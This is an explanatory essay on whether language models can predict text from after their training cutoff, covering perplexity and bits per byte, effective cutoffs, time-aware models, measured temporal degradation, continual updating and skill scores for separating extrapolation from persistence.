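# Can Language Models Predict Text from Later Periods? Temporal Generalization and Time-Aware Language Models

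## What does it mean for a language model to predict text from a later period?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers fit it to a large collection of documents that ends at some date, and people then use it on later text, such as this morning's news or next year's scientific abstracts. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) named a model's ability to predict text from beyond its training period "temporal generalization". Since language and the world change, one would expect predictions to get worse as the text gets further from that period, and this loss is called "temporal degradation". Studying it has a practical use in keeping deployed models up to date. It also bears on the more speculative question of whether a model can give a reasonable picture of documents that nobody has written yet.

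### Tokens, bits and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. Lazaridou and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,259 tokens, in which "contactless" can be split into "contact" and "less". Most current models do next-token prediction, which means they use all the tokens so far to give a probability for every token that could follow. Others do masked-word prediction, which means they fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models of this second kind on news sentences with a name or a date blanked out.

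The usual score for either kind is log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, so the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1024. We can use the sentence "The Fed chair is Powell" as an example. It refers to Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from February 2018 to May 2026. The probabilities here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

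| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| Fed | 1/1024 | 10 |
| chair | 1/32 | 5 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| Powell | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 24 bits over six tokens, or 4 bits per token. Perplexity is two to the power of that average, here 2⁴ = 16, and a lower value means better prediction. A perplexity of 16 means the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens at every step.

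Now suppose the document dates from June 2026, a few weeks after Kevin Warsh became Fed chair, and the sentence reads "The Fed chair is Warsh." A model trained only on older text might give his name a probability of 1/1024. The name then contributes 10 bits instead of 2, so the total rises to 32 bits and perplexity goes from 16 to about 40, all because of one token. In a document of a thousand tokens, the same eight extra bits would raise the average by less than a hundredth of a bit. Perplexity can therefore rise only slightly even when the model fails completely on the few words that convey new information.

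Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a different one cuts "Powell" into "Pow" and "ell", and the model is certain of "ell" once it has seen "Pow". The sentence still costs 24 bits, but spread over seven tokens, and perplexity drops to about 10.8 although the model predicts nothing better than before. For this reason *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) restricts perplexity to comparisons with a fixed tokenizer and reports bits per byte instead, which divides the total by the length of the text in bytes. The sentence about Powell is 24 bytes long, so it scores exactly 1 bit per byte under both tokenizers. The conversion rests on an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the total information in a text, as a given model measures it, stays the same however one segments it. Written out,

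bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂(perplexity).

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though it is often described as independent of it. They test this with an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, with one standard type of tokenizer, untrained models score best at a vocabulary of around 24,000. Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte before training. The toy sentence avoided this problem only because the two sets of probabilities had the same product. The consequence for work on later text is fairly mild, in that comparisons of one model across dates are more reliable than comparisons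 of different models on the same date.

Papers also differ in the units over which they calculate perplexity. Lazaridou and colleagues add up the bits for the pieces of each word and report perplexity per word. Dhingra and colleagues calculate it only over the blanked-out names and dates, so the numbers in the two papers are not comparable.

### Training cutoffs and timestamps

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text, or is meant to contain none. This date can be hard to determine. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month whose versions a model predicts best. They call this month the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, it matched the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy,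 March 2020. For the RedPajama model it fell in 2019, although the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. They attribute the gap to new web crawls, which contain a lot of old text, and to deduplication software, which misses near-copies. As a result, older versions of an article can outnumber the latest one.

The cutoff can also differ by source within one model. OLMo-2, an open model, has a documented cutoff of December 2023, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that text from the Federal Reserve's policy committee stops appearing in the model's main training data in November 2022. A researcher relying on the documented cutoff could wrongly assume that OLMo-2 had seen the committee's 2023 statements.

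Commercial models raise the same difficulty, and less of their data is open to inspection. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. Accuracy dropped for xAI's Grok-4 in late 2024, close to the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked for its cutoff. It dropped for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in September 2023, although the declared cutoff is July 2024, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. These dates are imperfect estimates of when the training text ends because the benchmark measures recall of events. A model can do badly on recent months because its training data holds few articles about them, or because its developers trained it to decline such questions.

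One way to avoid these problems is to train from scratch on text with a strict cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains 12 models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. This method still depends on document timestamps, which may record when someone published, last edited or crawled a page. A 2009 article collected in a 2023 crawl is still 2009 text. A timestamp is also a poor guide to the period the text describes, since a news story can cover a past war or a future election. In the news corpus that Dhingra and colleagues used, only 2.1% of sentences mention the year they were published, so the date usually gives a model information that the sentence lacks.

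### With and without the date

Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018, without their dates. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve until the end of January 2014, Janet Yellen until February 2018, and Jerome Powell after her. If we round the handovers to the start of the year and assume that "The Fed chair is ___" appears equally often in every year, four ninths of those sentences end in Bernanke, four ninths in Yellen and one ninth in Powell. A model that fits its training data perfectly will predict the three names in these proportions, which are right for the collection as a whole but wrong for every year in it, because each year has only one chair.

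This is a time-unaware model, and what it learns is a mixture over its training dates:

p(word | context) = Σₜ p(t | context) × p(word | context, t),

where t runs over the dates in the training data. The weights p(t | context) depend on the preceding text. If the article has already mentioned something that happened in 2012, most of the weight moves to 2012 and the years just after, and Bernanke becomes the likely answer. So a time-unaware model may well pick up a good deal about dates, but it has to infer the date from clues each time.

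A time-aware model takes the document's date as an input and learns p(text | date) directly. Dhingra and colleagues did this by putting a short string such as "year: 2018" before each training sentence. In the idealised example, a model given 2018 can put nearly all its probability on Powell, which saves log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, on the name. Their actual models behaved similarly. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the time-unaware model answered Yellen and the time-aware model answered Powell.

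This is weak evidence that either model can predict facts about a later year, even though the training articles for both ended in 2018. Powell had already held the office for most of 2018, so repeating the last known answer was enough. Both models also started from a version of Google's T5 trained on web text extracted in April 2019, so they could have been trained on some text from the test year, a problem known as leakage.

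Stating a date in an ordinary model's prompt does not make the model time-aware in this sense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings like "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was a past-tense verb or a present or future one. Across 13 models, the switch from past to present came on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. For one model family, they also counted which tenses follow which years in the training text and found a similar switching point, so the implied "now" seems to come from the mix of training text. When the prompt stated a different year, the models gave that year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses shifted to match it in only 1.7%.

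### Scoring, generating and answering

Discussions of whether models can predict later text often confuse three tasks that need separate evidence. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a widely used testing program that has a separate operation for each. The program can measure the probability a model assigns to a whole text, have the model write until a stopping point, or measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer to a question.

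Perplexity on a later document measures how well a model predicts each token given the true text before it. On 28 August 2026, for example, the Federal Reserve published Warsh (2026), *Keynote remarks by Chairman Warsh*, a speech at the Jackson Hole symposium. A model with a 2024 cutoff would assign high probability to the opening thanks and pleasantries, which would suit any central banker in any year, but low probability to the first appearance of "Chairman Warsh". After that, the model can copy the name from the preceding text. Lazaridou and colleagues found that their models did copy new words in this way.

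A model generating a document that could have been written later gets no such correction, because its own output becomes its context. There is also no single right text to compare with. If ten people had an equal chance in 2024 of becoming the next chair, a model that gave each of them 1/10 would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Its loss on the name in the real speech would still be 3.3 bits, and nine in ten of its invented speeches would name the wrong person. Those nine speeches could be entirely plausible, but perplexity on the real speech doesn't measure their plausibility, so judging them requires a separate standard.

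Answering a question about a later event is a narrower task than predicting later text. One question from Pęzik and colleagues is who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel early on 4 December 2024. A model given this question is told that the shooting happened and has to supply only the name (Brian Thompson, chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). A model can also get better at predicting text, measured in bits per byte, without answering more questions correctly. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the bits needed to encode a correct multiple-choice answer into those for giving one of the listed options at all, those for picking the right one, and those for spelling it out, and accuracy depends only on the picking.

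*Static Models, Dynamic World*, a survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), divides questions about later events into those whose answers are merely too recent for the model and those that the world has not yet settled. Who would chair the Federal Reserve in August 2026 was unsettled in 2024 and is now a matter of record. A model with a 2024 cutoff has the same information whether it is asked in 2024 or now, so researchers can test its forecasting on events that have already happened.

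### The central question

The mixture formula has no term for dates after the training cutoff, so although training teaches a time-aware model what to do with "year: 2018", it doesn't determine what the model does with a year it has never seen. Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 is asked for a news article dated 2028 that names the chair of the Federal Reserve. It might extrapolate from what it learned about change. Chairs serve four-year terms and Powell's second ends in 2026, so the model should give Powell less probability and other names more. It might instead follow the persistence baseline, repeating its last training year and predicting Powell as confidently as before. Or it might ignore the date and fall back on the mixture, which would bring back Bernanke and Yellen as likely names. These behaviors give clearly different predictions for the chair's name, but they agree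 on most words of most documents, because most of the language does not change in four years.

Some people hope to make predictions with language models by conditioning them on a future date, such as by asking for a research paper from 2040. If a model ignores an unseen date or treats it like the last year in its training data, it will produce present-day text with a future date on it.

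## How much worse do language models predict text written after their training?

The rise in a single model's perplexity on later and later documents is an imperfect measure of temporal degradation, because some months have harder documents than others, for example because the documents are longer. Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by training models in pairs.

### The paired experiment

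Each pair consisted of a time-stratified model, trained on documents from up to September 2017, and a control model, trained on the same amount of text taken from the end of 2019 backwards. The control model's training text therefore included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models predicted the same 24,000 unseen test documents, 1,000 from each month of those two years. Both were Transformer-XLs with 287 million parameters, so any difference in their perplexity in a given month should come from the dates of their training text.

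They did this for a public news crawl (WMT), their own much larger news collection (CustomNews), and abstracts of scientific papers from arXiv.

| Collection | Control perplexity | Time-stratified perplexity | Increase | Share of control's training documents from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
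| Scientific abstracts, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The older model's loss is higher by about 0.09 bits per word on WMT, 0.21 on CustomNews and 0.11 on the abstracts. These differences are modest compared with either model's average loss of about four bits per word. The gap widened over the two test years in all three collections, as the text got further from the older model's training period.

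The gap depends on the control as well as the older model. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger gaps on CustomNews and the abstracts to the recent growth of both collections, which gave those controls more text from the test period. When the control predicts an article from January 2018, it has also already trained on articles from the following 23 months, an advantage no real model could have. Many of those articles presumably discuss how the same stories turned out. The gap is therefore probably larger than the improvement a developer would get by retraining a model on time.

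Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty because none of its models was trained on text from the test years. They kept the 2018–2019 test documents and trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the training period back by six months each time until it ended in September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between training and test widened, to more than five years for the oldest model. The paired result also held when they moved the test period back a year at a time, for five test periods in all. It held for German news too, where perplexity was 26.79 for the control and 30.87 for the older model, which is 15.2% higher.

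The basic finding is solid for models of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about how well they extrapolate, because loss can also rise when later text contains things no predictor could have known in advance.

### Names, numbers and new words

The decline in performance varies widely between words. When Lazaridou and colleagues split the WMT results by part of speech, the older model fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on the names of politicians and public figures who came to prominence or changed position during the test years, such as Jair Bolsonaro and Mike Pompeo, and on terms like "MeToo" whose use in public debate was changing. Its predictions also worsened faster for text about politics and sport than for text about lifestyle.

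They also looked at "emerging new words", which appear at least 50 times in the test documents and are either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. They found 287 such words, with 87,636 mentions in total. Examples include "Ardern", the surname of the politician who became New Zealand's prime minister in late 2017, and "Novichok", the nerve agent used in the 2018 Skripal poisoning.

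| Words in the WMT test documents | Perplexity of the older model |
|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 |
| Emerging new words, all mentions | 109.73 |
| First mention in a document | 694.95 |
| Second mention, with the first still in the model's memory | 75.95 |
| Second mention, with the first out of memory | 2,719.25 |

The Transformer-XL's loss is about 9.4 bits on the first mention of a new word and about 6.2 bits on the second, provided the first is still in the model's memory. If the first has dropped out of memory, the loss on the second is 11.4 bits. The model has not learned the word lastingly and relies on its presence in the text being processed. This may matter less for current models, which can hold far more text in context than the Transformer-XL could.

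New names don't seem to explain most of the 6.3% gap. WMT documents average 551 words, so the emerging new words make up only about 0.7% of the test text. Even if the control predicted them as easily as an average word, which it surely didn't, they would account for roughly 0.015 of the 0.09 extra bits per word, or about a sixth. In the breakdown by part of speech, predictions worsen less for common nouns than for names, but common nouns are so frequent that they drive the overall trend. A large part of temporal degradation therefore comes from slightly wrong predictions of which ordinary things people will write about, and a generated document with that kind of error would hardly look out of date.

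### From perplexity to tasks

Lazaridou and colleagues ran two tests of whether the loss carries over to practical uses. In the first, they trained models on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019, and asked them 438 questions about who held various government posts in 2019. The models had to answer from memory, and accuracy fell substantially as the training text got older. In the second, models answered questions about a news article they were given. A model trained on news until the end of 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 articles as one trained until the end of 2009, so old training text may do no harm when a model can copy the answer from the article.

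Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, extended this to eight tasks using tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. For each task, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. They scored most tasks by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds. Over five years, the drop in score ranged from 1 point for guessing a review's star rating to 40 points for guessing whether a tweet came from a Republican or a Democratic politician. The drop also varied widely between tasks on the same kind of text. On tweets, scores fell by about 1 point per time step for telling whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organization, and by nearly 8 for identifying party affiliation.

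Some of this decline comes from the task rather than the language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, but by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a classifier that learned the old proportions would favor the wrong party. The reported averages also combine models trained before the test period with models trained after it, so they measure the effect of distance in time in either direction, not just the difficulty of predicting later text.

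Models trained on older text can also introduce outdated facts when they summarize newer articles. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians whose positions had changed. One 2021 article begins with President Joe Biden signing executive orders. PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on older text, replaced the correct title in the article with "Vice President", the outdated one from its training data.

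To see where such errors come from, Cheang and colleagues compared PEGASUS with a model that had the summarization training but no general pretraining. PEGASUS wrote more faithful summaries overall, but on BBC articles it produced outdated claims at a rate of 39.81%, compared with 33.33% for the model without pretraining. On CNN articles the two rates were much lower and about equal, at 3.94% and 4.72%. The outlets probably differ because the CNN training summaries mostly reuse the article's wording, while the BBC ones often depart from it, which teaches a model to fill in details from memory.

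The Biden error is a clear case of the persistence baseline, and a stronger one than a wrong answer about an unknown future would be, because the correct information was in the model's input. But PEGASUS is old and small by current standards, and the researchers chose the articles because they conflict with what such models learned in training, so these rates don't apply to news in general.

### Models with dated cutoffs

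These early experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Most larger models are hard to use for the same purpose because their real cutoffs are uncertain. Researchers in finance have provided an alternative, the point-in-time model, which developers train from scratch only on text available up to a chosen date. The researchers wanted to avoid lookahead bias, in which a model "predicts" an event such as the 2008 crash from earlier news when it has already read about the event itself. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish text from before 1918, the ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT models come in yearly versions with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Other developers have used much earlier cutoffs, as with the TypewriterLM of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

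*DatedGPT* presents 12 models with 1.3 billion parameters each and enforces their training cutoffs using the date a crawler collected each page. To check the cutoffs, it measures each model's relative perplexity on headlines about listed companies for every quarter from 2013 to 2024. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, relative perplexity stops falling at about 2020 and then rises steadily. The paper plots a similar curve for the 2017 model and reports the same pattern for all 12.

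If headlines became harder to predict after 2020, the curve for every model in the series would turn at the same point. The turning point instead moves with the cutoff, so it must come from the training text, which a single model could not have shown. Van Adrichem and colleagues used a similar pattern to find the effective cutoffs of ordinary models. However, the headline test is a check on leakage, and the paper that reports it gives no figures for how fast perplexity rises. The test confirms that degradation still occurs at 1.3 billion parameters, but not whether it is milder than it was in 2021.

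A later training cutoff made little difference to the general ability of the *DatedGPT* models. On seven standard benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, the instruction-tuned model with a 2013 cutoff averages 39.4 and the one with a 2024 cutoff averages 41.8.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. They fed web text to the model in chronological order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. This takes much less compute than training 12 models separately, but it means that later copies were trained on more text as well as newer text. The 2024 copy comes close to Google's Gemma-3-4B on some benchmarks of everyday reasoning and falls well behind on others. It averages 58.1% over seven tests, against 69.2% for Gemma. Kelly and colleagues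 think scale explains most of the remaining gap.

Their main experiment tested whether a model up to a year out of date can still extract useful information from new articles. For every year from 2014 to May 2020, they used the copy of the model saved the previous December to convert that year's financial news into numerical vectors, then built stock portfolios from those vectors. The portfolios did about as well as portfolios built with the final copy, which had trained on text from after the events.

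*DatedGPT* found a small advantage for models with hindsight on a related task, in which each model rated a headline as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return about 0.28 percentage points higher for the previous year's instruction-tuned model and 0.33 points higher for the 2024 model. The 2024 model had been trained on the period's vocabulary and may also have memorized what happened to the company. Its lead was small even with both advantages, which suggests that models can interpret text from the following year quite well, although interpreting a headline is much easier than predicting what it will say.

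### Has degradation shrunk with scale?

The best evidence comes from Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark, *TiC-LM*, uses 114 monthly releases, from May 2013 to July 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a model on the first month, then updated it on each later month in order. They saved a copy after every month and tested 12 copies, about a year apart, on pages from before, during and after the last month each copy had seen. They compared these copies with a model of the same size trained on all the months together.

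The table gives results for a model with 3 billion parameters and 440 billion training tokens, updated each time on only the newest month of data. The reference model is set at zero, so positive numbers mean worse prediction than the reference model. I converted the published differences in log perplexity to percentages.

| Test text | From earlier months | From the same period | From later months |
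|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| News sites | +7.4% | −0.1% | +10.4% |
| Wikipedia pages | +2.9% | +1.5% | +6.1% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | +1.7% | +4.6% | +15.3% |
| Manual for PyTorch (software released in 2016) | −2.0% | −0.2% | +19.1% |
| Manual for NumPy (software released in 1995) | +5.5% | +7.3% | +6.7% |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | +4.9% | +3.0% | +1.3% |

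Models of this size clearly still predict later text worse, and how much worse depends on the subject. The drop is largest for manuals for new software, since a copy saved in 2014 could not have been trained on any text about PyTorch, which did not exist yet. On the mathematics forum, however, copies predicted answers from later periods better than answers from earlier ones, because the most useful pages for that forum came from crawls before 2016 and the model gradually lost what it had learned from them.

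More surprisingly, models' accuracy falls faster on general web pages than on news. This may be partly because the mix of sites in the web archive changes, as well as their content. For instance, the share of pages from news sites and from Wikipedia dropped sharply in 2017. A model can therefore predict later text less accurately even if nobody's writing has changed.

Another part of the gap comes from the amount of training. The early copies had seen fewer tokens than the late ones, and they have the most later months to predict. Li and colleagues' Wikipedia results hint at how much this could matter. Predictions of proper nouns were 7.5% worse than the reference in later passages that had changed since the previous Wikipedia snapshot, and 5.8% worse in passages that had not. The difference would probably be bigger if new facts were the whole problem. But "unchanged" only means unchanged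 since the last snapshot, so some of those passages could be newer than the copy being tested.

To isolate the effect of size, Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same 220 billion tokens. On later months, the smaller model was 16.6% worse than its reference and the larger one was 17.5% worse. On the same month, they were 2.6% and 2.7% worse. The larger model predicted text better in absolute terms, but its disadvantage on later text didn't shrink. The gap was also slightly larger at 3 billion parameters for news and Wikipedia pages.

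Doubling the 3-billion-parameter model's training text from 220 to 440 billion tokens reduced its gap to the reference on later months from 17.5% to 15.6%. But the model improved more on the current month than on later months, going from 2.7% worse than the reference to 1.1% better, so the difference between the two grew.

This agrees with Lazaridou and colleagues' finding that enlarging their model from 287 to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity by 5.5% but did not significantly change how fast it rose over time. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text had lower perplexity on both news collections than the larger model trained without it.

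I put moderate weight on this conclusion. Two groups reached it four years apart with different data, but the largest model in either comparison has 3 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are far larger and go through much more training after the initial stage. A capable enough model might start to anticipate changes that a small one misses, though I see no sign of this in these results between 300 million and 3 billion parameters.

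### Updating a model on new text

If scale doesn't help, the remaining option is to keep training. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the simplest version, called dynamic evaluation, which works through the test documents in order of publication. The model is scored on its predictions for each document, then trains on that document for a few steps before moving to the next.

| Collection | Without updating | With updating | Control |
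|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 22.17 | 21.11 |
| CustomNews | 21.33 | 20.72 | 18.38 |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 20.98 | 21.38 |

Updating closed about a fifth of the gap on both news collections. On the abstracts, the updated model did better than the control, overtaking it after only about a week's worth of documents. That comparison slightly favours the method, since the control received no updates. Updating also slowed the decline, significantly on WMT and the abstracts, though perplexity on news still rose slowly.

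The updates helped most with the words whose predictions had worsened most. Perplexity on emerging new words in WMT fell by 40%, from 109.73 to 66.26, while overall perplexity fell by just over 1%. Because these words are rare, they account for only about a quarter of the total reduction in bits. Updating only the model's bias terms, about 198,000 of its 287 million parameters, worked nearly as well on all three collections as updating all of them.

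Updating also caused forgetting. On text from 2007 to 2017, Lazaridou and colleagues' updated model did worse than the original, and increasingly so for older years. The first column of the web table shows the same problem in a larger model. Li and colleagues largely fixed it with replay, which means mixing old text into each update. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, the loss on old web pages fell from 8.5% to 0.7%. With replay and a gradually declining learning rate, the continually updated model roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation.

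When each update replays text equally from every month so far, the model improves on the mathematics forum but gets worse on subjects that change quickly. For example, its loss on later PyTorch manuals rises from 19.1% to 26.9%. Luu and colleagues had earlier found that, when updating models for particular tasks, fine-tuning on labelled examples from the target year helped far more than further pretraining on unlabelled text from that year, which helped only a little.

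All of these methods give the model text from the period it has to predict, or from just before it. They don't make it noticeably better at predicting text from months after its training data ends. Li and colleagues tried ten ways of updating the 3-billion-parameter model on 440 billion tokens. The loss on earlier web pages ranged from slightly below the reference to 8.5% above it, while the loss on later pages stayed between 15.6% and 18.1% above the reference. Within that range, the methods that did better mostly concentrated on the newest month, and those that did worse spread their training evenly over the past.

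We would expect that ordering from the persistence baseline. If later text mostly resembles the most recent training text, a model should do best by learning the latest month well and forgetting older ones. A model that had learned trends might benefit from data covering a longer period, but there is little sign of that on general web pages. The comparison can't rule out such a benefit, however, because none of these models received the dates of their documents, and trends are hard to learn without dates.

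## How can a test tell extrapolation from repetition of the recent past?

A model's loss rises on later text for two reasons. Some of that text depends on events that nobody could have foreseen at the cutoff, and some continues changes that were already visible in the training data. Only poor predictions on the second kind of text are failures to extrapolate, but a curve of perplexity over time combines the errors on both kinds.

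### The loss that no predictor can avoid

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a paper about forecasting time series, separates the two with an identity from information theory. Imagine the best possible predictor with exactly the same information as the model, which here means text up to the training cutoff. The model's expected log loss is then

expected loss = H(later text | information at the cutoff) + KL(best predictor ‖ model).

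The first term is a conditional entropy, the expected loss of the best predictor. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits the model needs because its probabilities differ from the best predictor's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose again that in 2024, ten people other than Powell each had a 1/10 chance of being Fed chair by the summer of 2026. When predicting the chair's name in a speech from that summer, the best predictor in 2024 gives each of them 1/10 and loses 3.3 bits, whoever gets the job. A model close to the persistence baseline might give Powell 90% and each of the ten 1%, and so lose 6.6 bits. Half of that loss is unavoidable, and the rest comes from giving Powell too much probability. Even the best predictor's loss on the name rises from almost nothing on a speech from 2024 to 3.3 bits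 on the one from 2026, because the name is harder to predict.

In general, the unavoidable part of the error can only grow as the information gets older. An ideal predictor with text up to 2024 does at least as well on average on a 2026 document as one whose text stops in 2020, because it could ignore the last four years. Even an ideal model would therefore show temporal degradation, so degradation alone doesn't mean that a model failed to extrapolate.

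The identity also implies two ways to reduce the loss. The predictor can get more information, as when developers update a model on new text, or it can make better use of the information it already has. Extrapolation does the second, and it can reduce only the avoidable part of the loss.

A model's loss doesn't show how much of it is unavoidable. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains that, for text in general, separating the unavoidable part from the rest requires an estimate of the text's own entropy, which means asking people which words could come next. People are much less help with text from 2028, because they don't know what will happen either. But researchers can compare two models with the same cutoff on the same documents. The unavoidable part is the same for both models, so it cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other.

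### Persistence, trend and an updated model

A test of extrapolation therefore needs to compare several models' predictions of the same later documents. The persistence baseline could be a time-aware model given its last training year as the date, or an ordinary model whose training ended with the most recent text. A trend model extends a change found in text from before the cutoff. An updated model has also trained on text from the later period, though not on the test documents, and its loss indicates how much there was to learn from that period. Lazaridou and colleagues used such a model as their control.

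If L is each model's average loss on the later documents, a skill score built from the three is

skill = (L of persistence − L of trend) ÷ (L of persistence − L of updated model).

A score of 0 means the trend model did the same as persistence, and a score of 1 means it did as well as a model with text from the later period. A negative score means that carrying the trend forward made predictions worse. The same formula can score any other model. Meteorologists score weather forecasts in much the same way, against the naive forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

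Suppose a word makes up 1% of all tokens in one year, 2% in the next and 4% in the last year of training. Persistence predicts 4% for the following year, and a trend model that continues the doubling predicts 8%. If the true share is t and the prediction is q, the extra cost per token, ignoring context, is

t × log₂(t ÷ q) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − q)).

If the true share is 7%, the excess loss is 0.0565 − 0.0426, or about 0.014 bits per token, for persistence and about 0.001 for the trend. The trend's skill score is then 0.93. If growth stops at 4%, the trend has an excess loss of about 0.019 bits per token and persistence has none.

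These avoidable losses are small compared with the change in the unavoidable loss. A predictor with exactly the right share still needs 0.242 bits per token to encode whether the next token is this word when the share is 4%, and 0.366 bits when it is 7%. The persistence baseline's loss rises by 0.138 bits between the two years, and a perfect prediction of the share would remove only a tenth of that rise. The rise alone is therefore poor evidence that the model badly missed the change.

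Now suppose a test covers many words with this history, and half of them grow to 7% while the rest stay at 4%.

| Prediction | Extra bits if the share reaches 7% | Extra bits if it stays at 4% | Average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three training years (2.3%) | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.026 | −2.77 |
| Persistence (4%) | 0.014 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Trend (8%) | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.010 | −0.43 |
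| Compromise (5.5%) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.55 |
| Updated model (the true share) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The trend model does worse than persistence here, although growth continued for half of the words. Growth would have to continue in about 60% of cases for the trend model to match persistence. If we can't tell in advance which words will keep growing, the best prediction is 5.5%, a compromise. A good extrapolator would therefore often predict less change than the trend implies, and a researcher who expects 8% could mistake the lower prediction for persistence.

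The compromise scores only 0.55, although no predictor with the same information could beat it. The updated model has learned which words grew, which nobody could have known at the cutoff. So a score well below 1 can be the best possible, and the gap between a model's score and the updated model's is an upper limit on what better extrapolation could gain.

The first row of the table is roughly what a time-unaware model would predict with no clues to the date. A time-aware model that only repeats its last training year beats that prediction by 0.019 bits, which is more than any difference among persistence, the trend and the compromise. A time-aware model can therefore beat a time-unaware one without extrapolating, so to show extrapolation it has to beat persistence as well.

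Li and colleagues report half of this comparison for the web-page models in their *TiC-LM* benchmark. They compared each model with a reference model trained on every month. Even when they retrained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total, its loss was higher than the reference model's by about 0.24 bits per token on later months and 0.05 on the current month. The 0.24 bits roughly indicate how much extrapolation could help, though some of that gap must be unavoidable. They tested no trend model, so the skill score can't be calculated.

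### Which words, and how many periods?

A word with a 7% share would be about as common as "the". If all the shares in the example were a thousand times smaller, the extra losses would be about a thousand times smaller too, and persistence would add 0.00001 bits per token to the loss when the word grew. That would barely change a score over all words, so it makes sense to score changing words separately.

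But the researcher has to choose those words from the training period. A list of words that became popular after the cutoff contains no words whose growth stopped, so the trend always looks good on it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the same bias in tests that ask models to predict events that have already happened. When researchers write the questions from later news reports, the questions mostly concern things that did occur. On one set of yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues made this way, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

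The fact that a question can already be graded may also reveal its answer. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 is asked a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had been settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in Tao and colleagues' dataset were trivial for the same reason. A prompt for a later document can also reveal information. For example, a request for a 2026 article about "the new Fed chair" reveals that Powell is no longer chair.

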